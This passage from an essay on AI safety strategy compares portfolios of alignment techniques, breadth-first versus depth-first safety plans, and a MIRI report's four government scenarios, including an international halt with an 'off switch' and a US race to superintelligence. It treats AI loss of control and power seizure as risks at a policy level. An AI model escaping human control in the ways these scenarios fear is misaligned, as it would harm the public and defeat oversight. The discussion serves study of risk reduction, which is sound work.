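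Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring, safety testing and deployment rules, which may fail under other conditions. Not all seven techniques can protect the same system. Scientist AI needs a different design, and debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment together, whereas today's models acquire most of their abilities first. Incompatible techniques don't add layers of protection to each other, but they can still belong to the same research portfolio because developers can choose the one that turns out to work.

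### Breadth-first plans

Dickens counted eight conditions in Google DeepMind's safety plan. He calls it a depth-first plan because each step depends on the one before. He would like to see "breadth-first" plans, in which some actions still work if the assumptions behind others are false. For example, action X might depend on condition A, action Y on B but not A, and action Z on C but not A or B. At least one action then works if any of the three conditions holds.

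Suppose the three conditions are independent and each is 60% likely to hold. A plan that needs all three has a 22% chance of working, and a plan that needs any one of them has a 94% chance. However, spreading a budget across three actions, each relying on a different condition, can reduce the expected gain. Suppose an action that succeeds with the whole budget cuts the risk by 10 points, the cut is proportional to the square root of its funding, and a second success adds nothing. Funding the three actions equally then has an expected gain of 5.4 points, compared with 6 for funding only one, but it lowers the chance of achieving nothing from 40% to 6%.

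Google DeepMind's plan has some breadth, because it includes ways to limit the harm from a model that training failed to align. Dickens wants more breadth, especially at the start of a plan, where a single false assumption rules out the largest share of possible futures. He thinks companies should publish what they would do if a step failed, and governments should require them to prepare for a list of scenarios, such as fast and slow AI progress.

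One reader of his post suggested writing many stories about AI systems that behave well and including them in the training data of future models. The reader doubted that this easy measure would have much effect, but thought that many such measures might help together if they didn't interfere with one another. Another reader pointed out that spreading research across assumptions has limits. This reader saw no plan that would save us if a model could become vastly superhuman after 16 hours of training without any warning signs, but thought the evidence was against this.

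### Four scenarios for governments

According to Dickens, the broadest published plan is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a report from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. It compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher favour the one in which countries build an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. Countries would then use it to halt the most advanced AI development, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to continue safely.

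In the second scenario, the US government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. In the third, governments mostly leave AI companies alone. In the fourth, rival countries keep AI weak by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. "Lock-in" in the table means a lasting harmful situation, such as a global authoritarian regime.

| Scenario | What it mainly needs | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
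|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | International agreement and the means to enforce it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | A secure US lead, no war, aligned superintelligence and a way to turn it into stable control | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Fairly easy alignment, and defences that keep up with new weapons | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Rivals able to see and disrupt each other's projects in time | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

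Barnett and Scher list seven problems, any one of which would make the national project fail. The US could lose its lead, dangerous abilities could spread to terrorists or hostile states, or a war could break out. AI progress could stall, or the AI could be misaligned. Even if the project built a superintelligence, it might not give the US a decisive advantage, or the people in charge of it might seize power.

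### Fewer assumptions or different ones

Dickens reads the report as showing that the halt depends on the fewest conditions. Barnett and Scher name only two main assumptions about its feasibility, that enough countries can agree to it and that they can enforce it. But each includes several others. The US and China both have to agree, and so does any other country that could build dangerous AI, and the agreement has to survive changes of government. Enforcement depends heavily on controlling specialised computer chips, which becomes harder if better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed or if more countries learn to make them.

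Counting a plan's conditions is of little use unless we also know how likely they are. A plan with two independent conditions, each 40% likely, has a 16% chance of success, while one with seven, each 80% likely, has a 21% chance. Dickens acknowledges in a footnote that the joint probability is what really matters.

The halt depends mostly on different assumptions. It requires political will, which Barnett and Scher say is currently insufficient, but it doesn't require anyone to solve alignment quickly or win a race. Their low risk ratings are for a halt that countries have agreed on and can enforce, so they exclude the chance that the attempt fails. Their preference for a halt also depends on their belief that alignment is hard. Someone who thought it was easy would see less danger in the other scenarios and a bigger downside to delaying the benefits of AI.

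Governments could negotiate a halt now, act after a frightening accident, or abandon a national project that had become too dangerous. The US could also pause first and use its lead to negotiate with others. These routes to a halt are less independent than they look, because they all fail if leaders remain unwilling to stop. That unwillingness is the common cause, in the sense used for the ten safeguards. However, people can change leaders' willingness, unlike the difficulty of alignment, and a serious accident might increase it on every route at once.

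Barnett and Scher try to reduce the dependence on political will by asking governments to build the off switch before they agree to use it. Securing AI models, monitoring chips and planning for emergencies would also help against terrorism, so people who don't fear misaligned AI might support these measures. MIRI's *Summary* of the report describes the situation as of April 2026 as close to the light-touch scenario, and likewise recommends starting with the off switch if a halt isn't politically possible. Building the switch first is a good hedge because much of the work would be useful even without a halt, but it would not prevent a loss of control if nobody used the switch in time.

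A halt could also share a failure mode with some alignment techniques. Dung and Mai illustrate the problem of sacrificing too much capability with the example of building only AI systems as weak as those of 2010, which would be safe but which too many people would have reason to reject. A halt would require a similar sacrifice, though from a much higher level of ability. If governments and companies won't give up capability for safety, a halt will probably fail, and so will techniques that sacrifice a lot of capability, such as Scientist AI. A planner who supports a halt and wants a backup in case it fails should therefore also invest in techniques that companies would adopt voluntarily, such as representation engineering.
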